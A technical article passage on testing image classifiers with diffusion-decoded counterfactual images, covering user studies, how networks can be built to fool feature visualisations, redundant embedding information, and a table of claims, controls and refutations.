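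In a study of about 130 people, *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) compared counterfactuals with "alterfactual" images, which change only features that are irrelevant to the classifier. People who saw alterfactual images predicted the classifier's answers better than those who saw no explanation, and people who saw both kinds did better than those who saw only counterfactuals. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they understood which features mattered, so better predictions don't necessarily mean better understanding. Still, the result is a reason to show people edits that leave the decision unchanged alongside edits that flip it.

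Comparable studies of diffusion counterfactuals are hard to find. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) notes that there are fewer evaluations of visual counterfactuals than of attribution methods, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a decision. The pathologists who judged SCALE's images rated how plausible they looked, not whether they help someone predict a classifier's answers. A useful study would show participants decoded edits, then ask them to predict the classifier's answers on new photographs. A second group should see real photographs sorted by score, since this simple method did well in Sixt and colleagues' experiment.

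### Convincing pictures from misleading networks

A network can also respond differently to generated images and real ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this with feature visualisation, which searches for an image that activates one unit of a network as strongly as possible. They built a unit that responded to feathers in photographs, but visualising it produced an image of a doughnut.

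The network contained a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images. It let through the signal from a feather unit for photographs and from a doughnut unit for synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues could manipulate the visualisations of a whole layer this way, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

Their second method needs no classifier. It adds a filter for an unrelated pattern that responds only when a unit's activity rises far above its range on natural images. Suppose a unit's activity never exceeds 10 for photographs, and we add max(0, 20 · (a − 10)) to its activity a. The added term is 0 for photographs but 400 at a = 30. In a ResNet-50, this method gave all 512 units in a layer nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

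A diffusion decoder that doesn't use the encoder's gradients avoids the search that these tricks exploit. The round-trip test is still vulnerable because it runs the classifier on generated images. Someone could build a medical classifier that uses a patient's sex for real scans but ignores it for synthetic ones. Very large edits can also trigger responses that never occur with real images.

Ordinary networks may have a milder form of this problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared how feature visualisations and natural images activate each layer of an unmodified network, and found that the network processes them largely along different paths. One can run the same check on decoded images. At each layer, the activations for images decoded from unedited dog embeddings should resemble those for real dog photographs about as closely as the activations for two real dog photographs resemble each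 other. If they don't, the classifier's response to an edited image is weak evidence about its response to a photograph. Diffusion images look more natural than feature visualisations, so they may be more likely to pass this check, but looking natural to people doesn't guarantee that they will.

### When nothing changes

Editing an embedding along a direction may leave the picture unchanged for at least three reasons. Real images may hardly vary along that direction, so it carries no useful information. The decoder may not use the direction. Or the embedding may contain the same information elsewhere.

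Measuring how much the direction's coefficient varies across real photographs is a quick check on the first explanation. Inspecting the decoder can sometimes test the second, for example by showing whether RCDM's first layer discards the edit. With other decoders, one can decode real photographs with and without the attribute. If the decoded images don't differ in that attribute, the decoder probably can't draw it, and a different decoder or a direct test is needed.

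Redundant information is harder to detect. Suppose two numbers in an embedding both have the value 2 for faces with glasses, and the decoder draws glasses whenever their sum exceeds 1. Setting either number to zero leaves a sum of 2, so the glasses stay. Setting both to zero removes them. A classifier head with the same rule would also keep its decision after either single edit, even though it uses both numbers.

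Experiments suggest that this kind of redundancy is common inside networks, which would explain why Onoo and colleagues could recover photographs from very noisy activations. In PixArt-α, Ding shifted the plane's coordinates to the opposite viewing direction. At the next block, the decoded direction was about 95 degrees from the original, but by the final block the difference had fallen to 29 degrees, so later blocks had largely undone the shift.

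A classifier may use an attribute even if editing that attribute changes the picture but not the decision. The edit may have moved the score towards the decision boundary without crossing it, so it helps to check the score as well. Classifiers may also respond to several attributes, and a single counterfactual image may reveal only one of them. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* shows a case where either darker hair or an added beard changes the answer from "blond" to "not blond".

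The table lists the evidence and controls for each claim, including claims that rest on null results.

| Claim | Image evidence | Required control | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding encodes an attribute | Many samples from h show the attribute, and it changes when the source photograph does | Base rates in the decoder's training data, unusual photographs, an embedding from which someone has removed the attribute | The samples follow the base rates whatever the source shows, and neither a second decoder nor a flexible probe can recover the attribute |
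| A direction carries the attribute | Moving along it changes the attribute in many photographs and with many noise codes | Random directions of the same length, re-encoding, groups matched for correlated attributes | Random directions have the same effect, or the attribute stops changing once the groups are matched |
| The head uses the direction | None needed, because the direct test skips the image | A realistic step, signed changes in the score, random directions | The score stays the same across the whole observed range, on its own and in combination with other directions |
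| The whole classifier uses the attribute | The attribute visibly changes and the decision follows | A separate measurement of the attribute, the direct test, the effect of the remainder r, a comparison of real and decoded images | The decision returns to its original value when one undoes the other changes but keeps the attribute's new value |
| The embedding doesn't encode the attribute | Samples vary in it, and edits meant to change it leave the picture the same | Photographs known to differ in the attribute, a second decoder, a flexible probe | A probe or another decoder recovers the attribute |
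| The classifier doesn't use the attribute | The attribute visibly changes but the decision doesn't | Scores as well as decisions, many starting images, joint edits to redundant directions | The score shifts consistently when only the attribute changes, or a joint edit changes the decision |
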